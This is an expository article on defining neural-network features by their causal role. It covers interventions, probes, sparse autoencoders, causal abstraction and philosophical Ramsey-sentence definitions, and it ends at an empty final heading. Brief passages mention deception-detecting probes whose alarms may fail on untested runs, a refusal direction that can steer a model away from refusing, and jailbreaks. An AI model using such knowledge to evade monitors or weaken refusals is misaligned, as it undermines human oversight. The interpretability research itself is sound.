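# Explicit definability of causally characterised features in neural networks

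## Features, causal roles and definitions

A feature of a neural network is explicitly definable if a formula that mentions only the network's internal numbers gives the feature's value on every run. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how those numbers produce the network's behaviour, often describe a feature instead by what it does, stating which inputs set it and how the output changes when someone changes it. Logicians and philosophers of mind were the first to ask whether such a description guarantees an explicit definition, in their work on the terms of scientific theories and on mental states.

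### Layers, activations and interventions

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers fixed by training), adds up the results, and often passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A layer that uses ReLU turns a list a into ReLU(Wa + b), where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The output numbers are the layer's activations, and the list of them is its activation vector. A neuron is one position in that list.

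The weights stay the same from one run to the next, while the activations depend on the input. In a layer with d neurons, each run gives an activation vector, which is a point in d-dimensional space. The layer's activation space is the set of all values this vector can take. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers add their results to a shared vector called the residual stream. The vector at any depth is the sum of the original input representation and everything earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

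In an intervention, a researcher stops a network partway through a run, overwrites some activations and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as do(h := h̃), where h is the representation at some layer and h̃ is the chosen value that replaces it.

Interventions differ in their choice of h̃. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation, which sets a feature's value to zero, and steering, which adds a multiple of some direction to the activation vector. If ablation removes a behaviour, the feature was necessary for it on the inputs tested, and if steering produces the behaviour, the direction was sufficient in that context. Either operation can push the network into a state that no ordinary input produces, which makes the result hard to interpret.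 *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, gives a large-scale example of ablation, clamping active features to zero at chosen positions in a text and measuring the full effect on the model's output. The study also computed a linear estimate of each effect, which required less computation, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.8 in its case studies.

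An interchange intervention runs the same network on a base input and a source input, then replaces a feature's value in the base run with its value from the source run. The inserted value is therefore always one that the feature takes on some input, though its combination with the rest of the base run may still be new.

### What the word "feature" covers

Interpretability researchers use "feature" in at least three senses. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) started from the "interpretable properties of the input" to which neurons respond, such as the colour red or a dog's snout in a picture, but found this hard to turn into a definition. If every function of the input counts as a feature, so does "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". A definition limited to properties that humans understand would exclude others that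 a network might pick up, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold but that nobody has yet noticed. They tentatively settled on properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admitted that this is slightly circular.

In a second use, "feature" refers to something inside the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes means "an internal component of a model", such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. Iwan Williams had earlier traced the confusion in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, using a distinction from the philosophy of cognitive science between the content of a representation, which is what it is about, and its vehicle, which is the thing inside the system that carries that content. Elhage and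 colleagues use "feature" for both a curve in a photograph, which is content, and a curve detector, which is a vehicle.

In the remaining sense, which matters most for definability, a feature is a quantity that the network computes with. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, contrasts features of the activations, which are patterns that help to describe the activations statistically, with features of the model, "the features the model's own computations make use of". The activations can have features that the model doesn't use. Suppose that a network takes in two numbers, x and y, and that in all the data the pair happens to lie on some complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve and may well think it important, although nothing in the network's computation depends on it. A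 commenter under Williams's post said that some people find features by local statistics and others by their effect on the whole computation, and that both groups use the same word. The commenter thought this a subtler trap than the one about vehicles and contents.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), on how networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, usefully distinguishes three terms: a "feature" is the pattern in the input, a "feature vector" is the direction that encodes it in a layer, and a "feature activation" is the number that measures how strongly the pattern is present. Feature activation is closest to what a formula could define, and can be written as a function that assigns a number to each point of the activation space. A feature that is simply present or absent corresponds to the set of points at which it is present. Many functions on the activation space are of no use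 to the network, so a function must also have a causal role to be a feature in the Apollo sense.

### Three ways to say which feature is meant

The most direct way to specify a feature is to point to a component, such as neuron 412 in layer 9 or a particular direction in the residual stream. This identifies where to look but not what the component is for, and many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Pointing to a direction also supplies a formula, since the feature's value is then a weighted sum of activations, but that sum may not correspond to the intended feature.

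Researchers can also characterise a feature by listing or describing the inputs that activate it. If the strongest examples are all passages about one programming language, a researcher will label it as a feature for that language, but the label rests on correlation. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a feature whose top examples are very similar may still be irrelevant to the behaviour under study. It treats the causal question, whether editing the feature changes behaviour as predicted, as the hardest to answer.

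A feature's causal role is the pattern of what sets the feature and what changes downstream when someone changes it. It therefore covers what the network uses as well as what correlates with its activations. Unlike a neuron number, a causal role can carry over to a second network with different weights, but it does not specify where the feature is located. Barez and colleagues in effect combine location, correlation and causal role when they define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally matters to it.

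### The running-total network

A post from the Stanford AI Lab explains interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis about how it works is that it first adds the first two, then adds the third. On the base input (1, 3, 5) the answer is 9. If the running total 4 + 5 from the source input (4, 5, 6) replaces the running total in the base run, the answer should become 9 + 5 = 14. Suppose that swapping the value of one hidden neuron between the two runs also gives 14. That is a piece of evidence that the neuron holds the running total, and if the network and the hypothesis agree in this way on all inputs, the neuron has the same causal role in the network as the running total has in the simple algorithm. (Causal abstraction is the general theory of such matches.)

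In that example the running total sits in one neuron. A smaller network shows what happens when it does not. It has three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = x1 + x2 + x3

h2 = x1 + x2 − x3

output = h1

Let S be the running total x1 + x2, and let T be x3. Neither neuron equals S or T. But adding the two hidden activations cancels x3 and leaves twice the running total, while subtracting them cancels x1 + x2 and leaves twice x3. So

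S = (h1 + h2)/2 and T = (h1 − h2)/2.

We can recover the original values from S and T, since h1 = S + T and h2 = S − T. The pair (S, T) therefore holds exactly the same information as (h1, h2), in different coordinates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in the language model Llama, treats features in general this way. An invertible map rewrites the activation vector, and a feature is one dimension of the new space.

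The hidden layer here has no ReLU. On the input (1, 2, 4), the second neuron has the value −1. A ReLU would change this to 0, and the formula for S would then give 3.5 instead of the actual running total, 3. Elhage and colleagues point out that a function such as ReLU makes the neurons' own axes special because it acts on each neuron separately. Without such a function, one can apply an invertible linear map to a layer, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a network that behaves identically. One such network here has S and T as its hidden neurons and S + T as its output. It is therefore unsurprising that the running total lies along a diagonal.

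With (1, 2, 4) as the base and (3, 5, 9) as the source, the intervention puts the source's value of S into the base run and keeps the base's value of T. The description of the intervention has to mention T because "change S" is incomplete unless it specifies what stays fixed.

| Run | h1 | h2 | S | T | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 4) | 7 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Source (3, 5, 9) | 17 | −1 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
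| Base, with S from the source | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

With S = 8 and T = 4, the hidden activations become 8 + 4 = 12 and 8 − 4 = 4, and the output is 12. This is the sum of the source's first two numbers and the base's third (3 + 5 + 4), as it should be if S is the running total. The network also reaches the state (12, 4) without intervention, on the input (3, 5, 4), so the worry about unnatural states does not arise. If one instead copies only the neuron h1 = 17 from the source into the base run, the output is 17, because h1 includes the source's third number as well as the first two.

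The causal role of S is that the inputs x1 and x2 determine its value, x3 does not affect it, and raising S by one while holding T fixed raises the output by one.

Experiments on language models work the same way. One task in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, is to find the "carry the one" variable that a model may use when it adds two numbers. Entrants propose features in the residual stream at the second number. The benchmark's code then swaps the values of these features between runs and compares the model's answer with the answer a simple carrying algorithm gives under the same swap. Unlike in the toy case, nobody wrote down the model's equations in terms of carrying beforehand.

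### One feature, a formula, a check

The wording "the feature that does such and such" assumes that only one feature fits the causal description, but several may fit. Barez and colleagues caution against this assumption in the case of refusal, where a language model declines a request. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but other structures in the same model may also matter to refusal. Joshi and colleagues call the hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart an equivalence class. They compare these to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The number of candidates that remain depends on which interventions one can perform.

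If the role fits exactly one feature, there is still the question of whether a formula can define that feature. The formula may use only terms from a base vocabulary, which cannot include the feature's name. For S, activations and addition are enough, because S is the number that, added to itself, gives h1 + h2. The sentence about what sets S and what S changes is instead a functional definition, which picks out S as whatever satisfies a causal description. Philosophers write such descriptions as Ramsey sentences, with a variable in place of the name. Beth's theorem, a result in logic from 1953, gives conditions under which fixing a term uniquely guarantees an explicit definition of it. Monitoring a model in use requires a reading on every run, and a formula gives one from activations that are already available, without the extra runs and overwriting that interventions require. A formula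 is also definite enough for someone else to compute it and find where it goes wrong.

The last of the three problems is how to check a proposed formula and find where it goes wrong. For the running-total network, a few lines of algebra cover every input. Language models allow no such shortcut, so researchers test samples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition in locating variables of this sort, scores each proposal by the proportion of examples on which an interchange changes the output as expected. A high score does not show that the formula holds on untested runs, which may be the important ones for a monitor. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, that raises an alarm for deceptive reasoning. Researchers need targeted interventions to learn whether the alarm is false. According to Joshi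 and colleagues, even a successful intervention supports a claim only about the conditions tested. In their example of refusal, it does not show that the result will hold for a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's refusals.

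## How interpretability methods identify features

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders first give researchers a formula over the activations. Researchers test its causal role later, if at all. Causal abstraction reverses this order. The researcher states an algorithm, which gives each of its variables a causal role, and then searches the activations for something that plays that role. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of whether mechanistic explanations are unique, calls this approach "what-then-where". Activation patching, ablation and steering fall between the two approaches because they test a component or direction that the researcher has already chosen.

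### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects activation vectors from many inputs and labels each input according to whether it has some property, such as being written in French. Training then finds a weight vector w and a threshold t such that, as far as possible,

w · h > t

holds for the activation vectors h of French inputs and fails for the others. Here w · h is the weighted sum w1h1 + … + wdhd. The result already has the form of an explicit definition. It uses only activations, constants, addition, multiplication and order, and it divides the whole activation space in two with a flat boundary. If the property is a quantity, the researcher drops the threshold and uses the weighted sum itself. The formula S = (h1 + h2)/2 for the running total is a probe with weight vector (½, ½).

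Barez and colleagues recount that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, as researchers catalogued the information present in activations. But a network may not use information that a probe can read. In the running-total network, a linear probe with weights (0, 1) reads x1 + x2 − x3 exactly, because the second neuron, h2, computes it. The network outputs only h1, so changing h2 while holding h1 fixed does not affect the output. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that even networks with random weights make many functions of the input linearly readable, so a successful probe may not have found anything the network learned in training.

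Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose work Shi and colleagues review, restricted their probes to a few neurons at a time and found single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The neuron in the larger model therefore detected French well but had very little causal effect on the model's predictions.

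A low score for a linear readout also does not show that a feature is missing, since a slightly richer formula may recover it. Suppose that one neuron stores two rare, independent features f1 and f2, each either 0 or 1, as h = f1 − f2. The best linear estimate of either feature's value accounts for only half of its variance, however rare the features are. But ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover f1 and f2 respectively, except when both features are present. The threshold h > ½ would also work for f1.

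### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activation vectors from a much longer list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few may be nonzero at a time. The list is long because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An encoder computes each latent and a decoder adds up the reconstruction:

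zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = z1D1 + z2D2 + … + c

The vector uᵢ is the encoder row for latent i, and bᵢ is its bias. Dᵢ is the direction the latent contributes to the reconstruction ĥ, and c is a constant vector. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the latents' activity.

Latent i is active exactly where uᵢ · h > −bᵢ. This is the same formula as a probe's, with uᵢ as the weight vector and −bᵢ as the threshold, but nobody chose the property in advance. In the JumpReLU variant, each latent has a learned threshold θᵢ, and zᵢ equals uᵢ · h + bᵢ where that value exceeds θᵢ and zero elsewhere. The encoder row uᵢ and the decoder direction Dᵢ may differ, so a researcher who reads a feature with uᵢ and edits it along Dᵢ assumes that both vectors correspond to the same feature.

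Researchers work out what a latent means after training, from the inputs that activate it or from ablations like those in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. That paper's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were live, but neither number is a count of the model's features. Barez and colleagues list dead latents, duplicates, and latents that differ from one training run to another among the known failures. Another failure, absorption, creates exceptions to a latent's definition. A latent for words that start with a certain letter may not activate on some of those words because a more specific latent activates instead. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations independently, reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in Gemma-2-2B but explained two percentage points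 less variance.

An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activation vectors, so it can also devote latents to patterns that do not matter to the network. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary autoencoder that assigned 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activations along that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained partly on the model's output, with added terms for reconstructing later activations, assigned two latents to that direction.

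A formula can still acquire a causal role later. Makelov and colleagues (2025) built directions from labelled examples in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, for a task in which the model must name the person who receives something. Each direction is the mean activation for one value of a labelled attribute, minus the overall mean activation. Shi and colleagues report that reconstructions from these directions preserved the model's behaviour on the task, that the model lost the behaviour when the directions were removed, and that editing them had the effect of patching in a different activation. However, the researchers already knew from earlier causal work which attributes to label.

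### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching is usually an interchange intervention on one component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with subject–verb agreement. The researcher runs the model on the base input "The manager", but replaces the component's activation with its value on the source input "The managers". The component's indirect effect is how far this shifts the model's preference from "is" towards "are". An ablation can set an activation to zero, or replace it with an average or with its value on an unrelated input.

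The choice matters because an average can be a value the network never produces. Mueller cites an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the circle's centre, which no input produces.

None of these tests produces a formula for the feature. The researcher has to choose the component first, and the test then adds information about its causal role. Ablation adds the least information. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ablation study treats a concept as either present or erased, with no variable for the values the concept can take. It can show that a model uses a concept, but not how.

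Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α is a strength. This specifies how to change a feature but gives no rule for reading its value. Geiger and colleagues observe that steering can work even along a direction in which the activations have the same value on every input. A formula that read the feature's value along that direction would give the same number on every normal run, so an interchange intervention would have no effect because the source and base values would be identical.

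### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. A solution gives every variable a value that agrees with its mechanism. A model without loops has exactly one solution. A hard intervention replaces some of the mechanisms with constants. A neural network is a causal model with a variable for each neuron, and a short algorithm such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third" is also a causal model.

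An alignment connects the network L to the algorithm H. For each variable X of the algorithm, it picks out a group of neurons and a function π_X that turns the group's activations into a value of X. The groups do not overlap, and the alignment ignores any neurons left over. Together these functions form the alignment map τ, which translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. They also translate an intervention i on whole groups of neurons into an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L under the alignment if, for every intervention i that the translation covers,

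τ(Solve(L with i)) = Solve(H with ω(i)).

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result into a state of the algorithm must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

A definition of X in terms of activations has to come from π_X. The researcher supplies this function for the inputs and outputs. For an intermediate variable, Geiger and colleagues run the network and the algorithm on the same input and pair the group's activations with the algorithm's value of X. This gives a lookup table that is defined only for states of the group that some input produces. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of X, the table is inconsistent, the abstraction fails, and no formula over those activations could define X.

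Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a task they call hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y1) and whether the second pair matches (Y2), then checks whether Y1 and Y2 are equal. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that the first four neurons of its first hidden layer correspond to Y1 and the next four to Y2.

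Suppose the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. In the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), only the second pair matches. Putting the source's Y2 into the base run of the algorithm makes both intermediate variables True and changes the answer to True. The corresponding intervention in the network copies four activations from the source run, and the network's answer also changes to True.

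Three shapes in four positions give 3⁴ = 81 inputs. There are therefore 6,561 pairs of a base and a source for an intervention on one intermediate variable, and 531,441 combinations for an intervention on both with separate sources. The researchers used a program to check that the network and the algorithm agree in every case. In this network, a formula can also replace the lookup table. The four neurons for Y1 hold the positive and negative parts of the differences between the numerical codes of the first two shapes, so Y1 is True exactly where the four activations sum to zero. This formula comes from reading the weights, and the interchange test alone would not have supplied it.

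Few trained networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the score that *MIB* uses for proposed variables. For a chosen distribution of interventions,

IIA = the probability that L with i and H with ω(i) give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the same as ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. IIA compares only outputs, while the full condition for abstraction compares all of the algorithm's variables.

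### Learning the alignment

In the hand-built network, the researchers knew which neurons to group. When they trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS) handles such cases by learning a rotation of the activation space, which allows it to find a variable spread over many neurons.

The researcher chooses a variable of the algorithm, a place in the network and a number of dimensions k. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, the algorithm determines the output expected when the variable's value in the base is replaced by its value in the source. The method rotates the two inputs' activation vectors with an orthogonal matrix R, copies the first k coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts R to bring the network's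 output closer to the expected one, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) gives typical sample sizes of 10,000 interventions for training and 1,000 for validation and testing.

If A consists of the first k rows of R, the candidate formula for the variable is Ah, a list of k weighted sums. Swapping it from a source vector s into a base vector b gives

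b + AᵀA(s − b),

where AᵀA(s − b) is the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses an intervention of this form to study syntax, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies DAS to a model's choice of pronouns.

For the running-total network, A has the single row (1/√2, 1/√2). The base vector was (7, −1) and the source vector was (17, −1), so they differ by (10, 0). The part of this difference along the diagonal is (5, 5), so the intervention gives (12, 4), the same state as before. The coordinate is (h1 + h2)/√2, which is √2 times the running total, so dividing it by √2 completes the definition.

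Defining the variable explicitly requires a function from the subspace's k coordinates to the variable's value. This function can be much harder to find when k is large. Any rotation within the subspace leaves every swap unchanged, so swap tests cannot determine what each coordinate represents.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested several algorithms against GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=". The algorithms differ in what an intermediate variable P represents. The model has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream at each of the prompt's six tokens. At every layer, DAS searched for P in subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, and the results were stable across these sizes. An algorithm in which P represents only one of the three numbers could be aligned with the model up to layer 4. By layer 11 the model had finished adding,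 and only the algorithm in which P represents the complete sum still fitted.

That last algorithm had perfect interchange accuracy at all 12 layers, including early ones where the three numbers were still separately available. A subspace that holds X, Y and Z separately also passes the test, because swapping all three numbers swaps their sum. A layer can therefore score perfectly for "P is the sum" before any numbers have been added. The sum is definable at such a layer, but the formula that defines it must include the addition.

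The study proposed combining algorithms, so that different inputs use different ones. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) instead looks for the inputs on which a single alignment works. It runs DAS, then draws a graph that connects two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Densely connected clusters mark the part of the input space where the interpretation holds. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of DAS in which the alignment map can be any learnable invertible function, not only a rotation. If that function is unrestricted, however, an alignment becomes too easy to find.

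### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims, numbered L1 to L6, that a researcher might make about a feature. The table below places DAS according to their definitions. A transcoder, listed at L4, is a sparse substitute for part of a layer's computation.

| Level | Claim | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the activations than without them | Probes |
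| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy | Probes |
| L3, identification | The method recovers the feature's own direction, apart from order, sign and scale | Sparse autoencoders, under further assumptions |
| L4, functional substitution | The model behaves the same with a reconstruction in place of the original | Transcoders, some autoencoders |
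| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Patching, ablation, steering, DAS |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts internal and behavioural counterfactuals that it was not fitted to | DAS in part, through tests on new interventions |

Shi and colleagues stress that these levels are kinds of evidence and that a higher level does not always imply the lower ones. A steering experiment reaches L5 only if the behaviour changes through the pathway the researcher had in mind. DAS can predict how a model will behave under new swaps, but L6 also covers what happens inside the model, which IIA does not measure.

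To explicitly define a causally characterised feature, a researcher needs evidence about the same feature at both L2 and L5. A probe may give an accurate formula for something the network doesn't use. Patching may show that an entire layer's output matters without giving a formula for anything in it. DAS comes closest to supplying both kinds of evidence, because it reads and swaps the same subspace.

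### Redundant causes and broken chains

The evidence at L5 comes from counterfactual tests, in which a researcher changes something and checks whether the output changes. One of two problems Mueller discusses with these tests is overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each is sufficient on its own. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at once, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so testing one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause.

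The same can happen with two neurons A1 and A2 that feed a third, B = min(1, A1 + A2). If A1 and A2 both have the value 1, ablating either one leaves B at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) measures this kind of dependence between two connections in a network as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. For these neurons, ablating both lowers B by 1 and ablating either alone lowers it by 0, so the interaction has size 1.

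A related pattern is preemption, where one cause prevents another from operating. Language models contain backup attention heads, which take over when a researcher ablates the main ones. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which Alice has bad credit, but a bank denies her a loan because she is a woman, without checking her credit. If she were a man, the bank would check her credit and still reject her, so her gender appears to make no difference. The logician Joseph Halpern addresses this by holding part of the situation fixed. If we change only her gender and keep the fact that she did not fail a credit check, she gets the loan.

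In 2024 Mueller recommended testing sets of components and combining ablation with injection, which sets an inactive component to a high activation. He cautioned that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that redundant components usually add to one another's effects, so each can still be detected. But *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating single units in a language model changed its predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats, because training had spread each feature over many units. It recommends ablating the feature's direction instead, which removes the feature from all the units at once.

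*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any one carrier of the information changes the behaviour, but ablating any one does not remove it, so patching would identify every carrier and single ablations would identify none. Testing all subsets is possible for small groups, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this for groups of neurons. It also finds that zero ablation and resampling, which inserts a value from another input, give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A description of a causal role therefore has to specify the kind of intervention as well as the component.

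*Representation in large language models* (2025) defends interventions despite these difficulties, arguing that redundant causes are common in brains too and that every science that studies complex systems by intervening on them has to develop control conditions. This is a fair reply to anyone who would give up on interventions, but it does not help with a definition that begins "the neuron that causes", because two redundant neurons can fit that description equally well.

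The other problem Mueller raises is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The running-total network has the same structure if we add a neuron that computes S from h1 and h2. Raising x3 by one lowers h2 by one, and lowering h2 alone would lower S. But raising x3 also raises h1 by one, and the two changes cancel. So S does not depend on x3, even though S depends on h2 and h2 depends on x3.

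Mueller cites a condition from Halpern that guarantees transitivity. If A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C as long as A can produce every value of B and every causal path from A to C passes through B. Single neurons rarely meet this condition because information can take many other routes, but the full residual stream at a given layer may meet it. Mueller therefore advises researchers to treat each link in a causal graph as a local claim.

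Mueller shows what methods can miss when they measure effects only on the final output. His example is a feature in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that helps to continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis had kept only components that affect the final output, and its graph showed nothing leading to the feature. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, he found detectors for particular numbers, which fed detectors for lists of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing sequences. The earlier graph contained the feature's effects but almost none of its causes, which are half of its causal role. *Skill Path* (2024) applies both of Mueller's warnings to neurons. Confirming that A affects B and that B affects C does not confirm that A affects C, and testing one cause on its own may hide the effects of others.

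## Defining a feature by what it does

Functionalism, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, identifies a mental state with whatever plays a certain causal role. To turn such a role into a definition, functionalists borrowed a general method from the philosophy of science. The method works equally well for the features of a neural network.

### Belief and desire

A belief that there is food in the refrigerator and a desire to eat can together lead to a trip to the kitchen, but neither does so alone. *An Inconsistency in Functionalism* (Bealer 1978) uses this example to explain why functionalists thought that neither attitude can be defined by behaviour alone. Any account of what beliefs or desires make people do has to mention both. The same problem affects their causes. Going without food produces a desire for food in someone who believes that eating relieves hunger, but perhaps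 not in someone who expects eating to cause cramps.

Functionalists responded by defining belief and desire together. On this account, belief is the relation that, together with some second relation, produces behaviour in the way just described, and desire is that second relation. The philosopher David Lewis considered this an advantage over behaviourism, the earlier view that mental terms can be defined from behaviour. A behaviourist can use one mental term to define another only if the terms can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones, and belief and desire do not seem to have such an order.

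### The Ramsey sentence

We write the whole theory of belief and desire as one long sentence, A(T, O), called the causal specification. T stands for the terms that need definitions, here "believes" and "desires", and O stands for the base vocabulary. Earlier philosophers wanted O to contain only words for observable things. Lewis required only that people already understood the O-terms before the theory introduced its new ones (*Theoretical Terms in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). Papineau's *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996) adds that O must include words for causal links, such as "causes". Without them, we can only specify which things occur together, and unintended candidates will fit the specification.

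In a paper of 1929, F. P. Ramsey replaced the name T with a variable F and put "there is an F such that" in front:

∃F A(F, O).

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. For belief and desire, it is ∃B ∃D A(B, D, O), which contains no mental words. It still implies exactly the same statements in the base vocabulary as the original theory. Suppose we can prove one of these statements, Q, from A(T, O). The proof uses nothing about T except that it satisfies A, so it would work for anything else that does. The existence of some such thing is therefore enough to prove Q.

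Lewis illustrated the idea with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). A detective describes what three people did, calling them X, Y and Z, and we later learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order. Lewis says that these three realise the detective's theory. They uniquely realise it if no other assignment of people to X, Y and Z makes the story true.

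The Ramsey sentence says only that something fits the specification, without saying that T is the thing that fits. Rudolf Carnap therefore supplemented it with a conditional:

∃F A(F, O) → A(T, O).

If anything satisfies A(F, O), then T does. Carnap regarded the Ramsey sentence as the factual part of the theory and this conditional as the part that gives T its meaning. But if several things satisfy A(F, O), the conditional does not determine which of them T is. Carnap accepted this, and in 1961 he defined T with an operator that means "some F such that A(F, O)", which selects one candidate without specifying which.

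Lewis did not accept this. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he let T name the thing that satisfies A if there is exactly one, and nothing if there are none or several. T can then be eliminated, because with theoretical terms, "to define them is to show how to do without them". Papineau gives the example of atoms. Even if we define atoms as the smallest parts of matter that chemistry can separate, with a different kind for each element, combining in simple whole-number ratios, it is still an empirical discovery that anything fits this description.

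Lewis's demand for uniqueness remains controversial. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, David Balcarras's *Defining theoretical terms* (2026) clarifies and motivates the demand but objects to Lewis's logic, in which every identity between two empty names is true. In that logic, if nothing fitted the specification for belief and desire, "belief is the same thing as desire" would be true.

### Some candidate, every candidate or the only one

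Bealer separates three ways to turn a specification into a definition and names them after Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis. With one term to define, they are:

Ramsey constant: x has T if and only if ∃F [A(F, O) & F(x)]

Carnap constant: x has T if and only if ∀F [A(F, O) → F(x)]

Lewis constant: x has T if and only if ∃F [A(F, O) & ∀G (A(G, O) → G = F) & F(x)]

Here G = F means that G and F hold of the same things. On the Ramsey definition, x has T if some property that satisfies A holds of x. The Carnap definition requires every property that satisfies A to hold of x. On the Lewis definition, exactly one property satisfies A, and x has it. The philosopher H. P. Grice used the first form in 1975 to define psychological terms. Written out for belief, it is

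x believes p if and only if ∃B ∃D [A(B, D, O) & B(x, p)].

The three definitions agree whenever exactly one candidate satisfies A. To see how they can differ otherwise, suppose that a small network has only three activation states, a, b and c, and that A requires a feature T to be present in a and in exactly one of b and c. Two sets of states satisfy A, {a, b} and {a, c}. The table compares this case with one in which A also requires T to be present in b and one in which A is contradictory.

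| Sets that satisfy A | Ramsey constant | Carnap constant | Lewis constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {a, c} | a, b, c | a | no states |
| {a, b} only | a, b | a, b | a, b |
| None | no states | a, b, c | no states |

In the first row, none of the three definitions gives a set that satisfies A. The Ramsey constant merges the candidates, so it includes both b and c, although A allows only one of them. The Carnap constant keeps only what the candidates share, which can still be useful if read as a list of the states in which T is definitely present. The philosopher Holger Andreas has developed a similar semantics from Carnap's ideas, in which a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible interpretation and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. On this semantics, "T is present in a" is true, while "T is present in b" is indeterminate.

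Bealer gives two even simpler cases in abstract form, which we can restate for networks. Suppose all we say about T is that it is present only on French inputs. Any set of states that occur only on French inputs satisfies this description, including the empty set. The Ramsey constant therefore holds in every such state, however narrow the intended feature was, and the Carnap and Lewis constants hold in no state. Now suppose we say that two features, T1 and T2, are each present only on French inputs and are not the same feature. This description is consistent. But we have described T1 and T2 identically, so their Ramsey constants hold in exactly the same states. Putting these definitions back into the description therefore produces a contradiction.

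### The running total by its role

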